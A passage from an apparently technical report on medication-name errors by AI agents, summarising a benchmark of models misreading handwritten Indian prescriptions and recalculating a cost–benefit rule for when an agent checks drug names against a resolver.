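The third study, *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, September 2026), tested four models on photographs of 200 real handwritten prescriptions from clinics in India. Each model read every prescription three times, for 600 runs per model, and had no database to consult. It had to copy what was on the page and supply each drug's active ingredient, which Indian prescriptions rarely include because doctors usually write the brand name.

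The researchers counted a medication fabrication whenever a model invented a drug or gave the wrong ingredient for a real one:

| Model | Medication fabrications in 600 runs | Average per run |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 1.00 |

Most of these were wrong ingredients, though Somil and colleagues don't give the exact split. The scoring accepted synonyms and different salts of the same drug, so harmless differences in naming did not count as errors. But the figures are per prescription, not per name, so they can't be used directly as *p* in the decision rule.

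A gate can miss this kind of error. If the agent orders the right brand, the gate's brand lookup finds nothing wrong, but the interaction and allergy checks may have used an ingredient that the model supplied from memory. Looking up the ingredient costs about a cent, while having the model read the prescription costs between 4 and 24 cents. However, the resolver has to cover the right country, and RxNorm is built around drugs sold in the United States.

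None of the three studies compares a tiered policy with one that checks every mention. They show that a model's memory is a weak safeguard for the names an agent leaves unchecked, but they don't measure how many of the resulting errors would harm anyone.

### What this changes in the decision rule

The table compares the narrowest tiered policy, which checks only the substance in an order, with a policy that looks up every name. It uses the same illustrative costs as above.

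| Error | Check only at the order | Look up every name | Cheapest remedy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early wrong name steers the plan | Misses it | Catches it if the lookup shows the ambiguity | Accept only the user's words or documents as the source | $1 per question |
| Wrong name in advice | Misses it | Often catches it | Look up names before sending the advice | 1 cent per name |
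| Right name, harmful advice | Misses it | Misses it | Ask about the intended use | $1 |
| Agent enters the wrong allergy | Misses it | Depends on the resolver | Compare the entry with the patient's words | 1 cent, or $1.01 with a question |
| Allergy record is already wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Flag rare allergies for review | $5 or more per review |
| Interaction check skips a name | Misses it | Misses it unless the program reports failures | List the unchecked names | Under 0.1 cent |
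| Program misjudges what matters | Misses it | Catches some, since the lookup still runs | Require checks for all ordering tools | Only the checks |
| Valid code for the wrong substance | Misses it | Misses it | Compare the drug with the patient's condition | Up to $1 per alert |

A check is worth running if p × q × d × L > c, where *q* is the chance that an error reaches an action and *d* is the share of errors the check catches. In the earlier calculation, *q* was 1 percent for each background name. That figure is too low if it counts only errors that reach orders, because an error can also reach a person through advice, a record or an interaction check.

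Suppose a name has a 1 percent chance of affecting an order, a 5 percent chance of affecting advice that someone follows, a 3 percent chance of entering another record and a 5 percent chance of spoiling an interaction check. These values are assumed. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is q = 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 13 percent. With the other values unchanged, a silent lookup of that name is worth about $3.30 instead of 25 cents.

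The next table recalculates the pharmacy session with a higher *q* for all eleven background names. Each figure is the cost of the checks plus the remaining expected loss. In the last column, the twelve questions lower the user's catch rate from 50 to 25 percent.

| *q* for background names | Strict check only at the order | Silent lookups for all, one confirmation | Strict checks for all | Strict checks for all, tired user |
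|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19.01 | $16.37 | $26.00 | $32.93 |
| 5% | $41.01 | $27.37 | $31.50 | $41.18 |
| 10% | $68.51 | $41.12 | $38.37 | $51.50 |
| 20% | $123.51 | $68.62 | $52.12 | $72.12 |

As *q* rises, checking only at the order quickly becomes the worst option. Silent lookups with one confirmation remain the best until *q* reaches 8 percent, above which asking about every name is better. If the questions tire the user, that point moves up to about 25 percent. Few sessions will have eleven background names that risky, so it makes more sense to raise *q* only for names used in advice, allergy lists or interaction checks, and to leave it low for the rest.

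Errors like the phosphate prescription lower *d* instead. Suppose a lookup catches half of ordinary name errors but misses every error where the original wording is a valid name for the wrong substance. If four in five errors are of that kind, *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. At the original *q* of 1 percent, a background lookup is then worth 5 cents, and it stops paying for itself when *d* drops below 0.02.

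When d = 0, the left side of the rule is zero, no matter how dangerous the drug is or how certain it is to reach the patient. Repeating the lookup with the same wording, or doing it earlier, adds nothing. The money is better spent on evidence that doesn't depend on the name, such as the patient's diagnosis or blood results.

Acting on that evidence costs more. In the Chicago study of indication alerts, clinicians saw about 724 alerts for each name confusion caught. If each alert cost $1, each catch would cost $724. That would be worth paying to prevent a $10,000 loss, but not to save a laboratory from having to return a $100 bottle of solvent.
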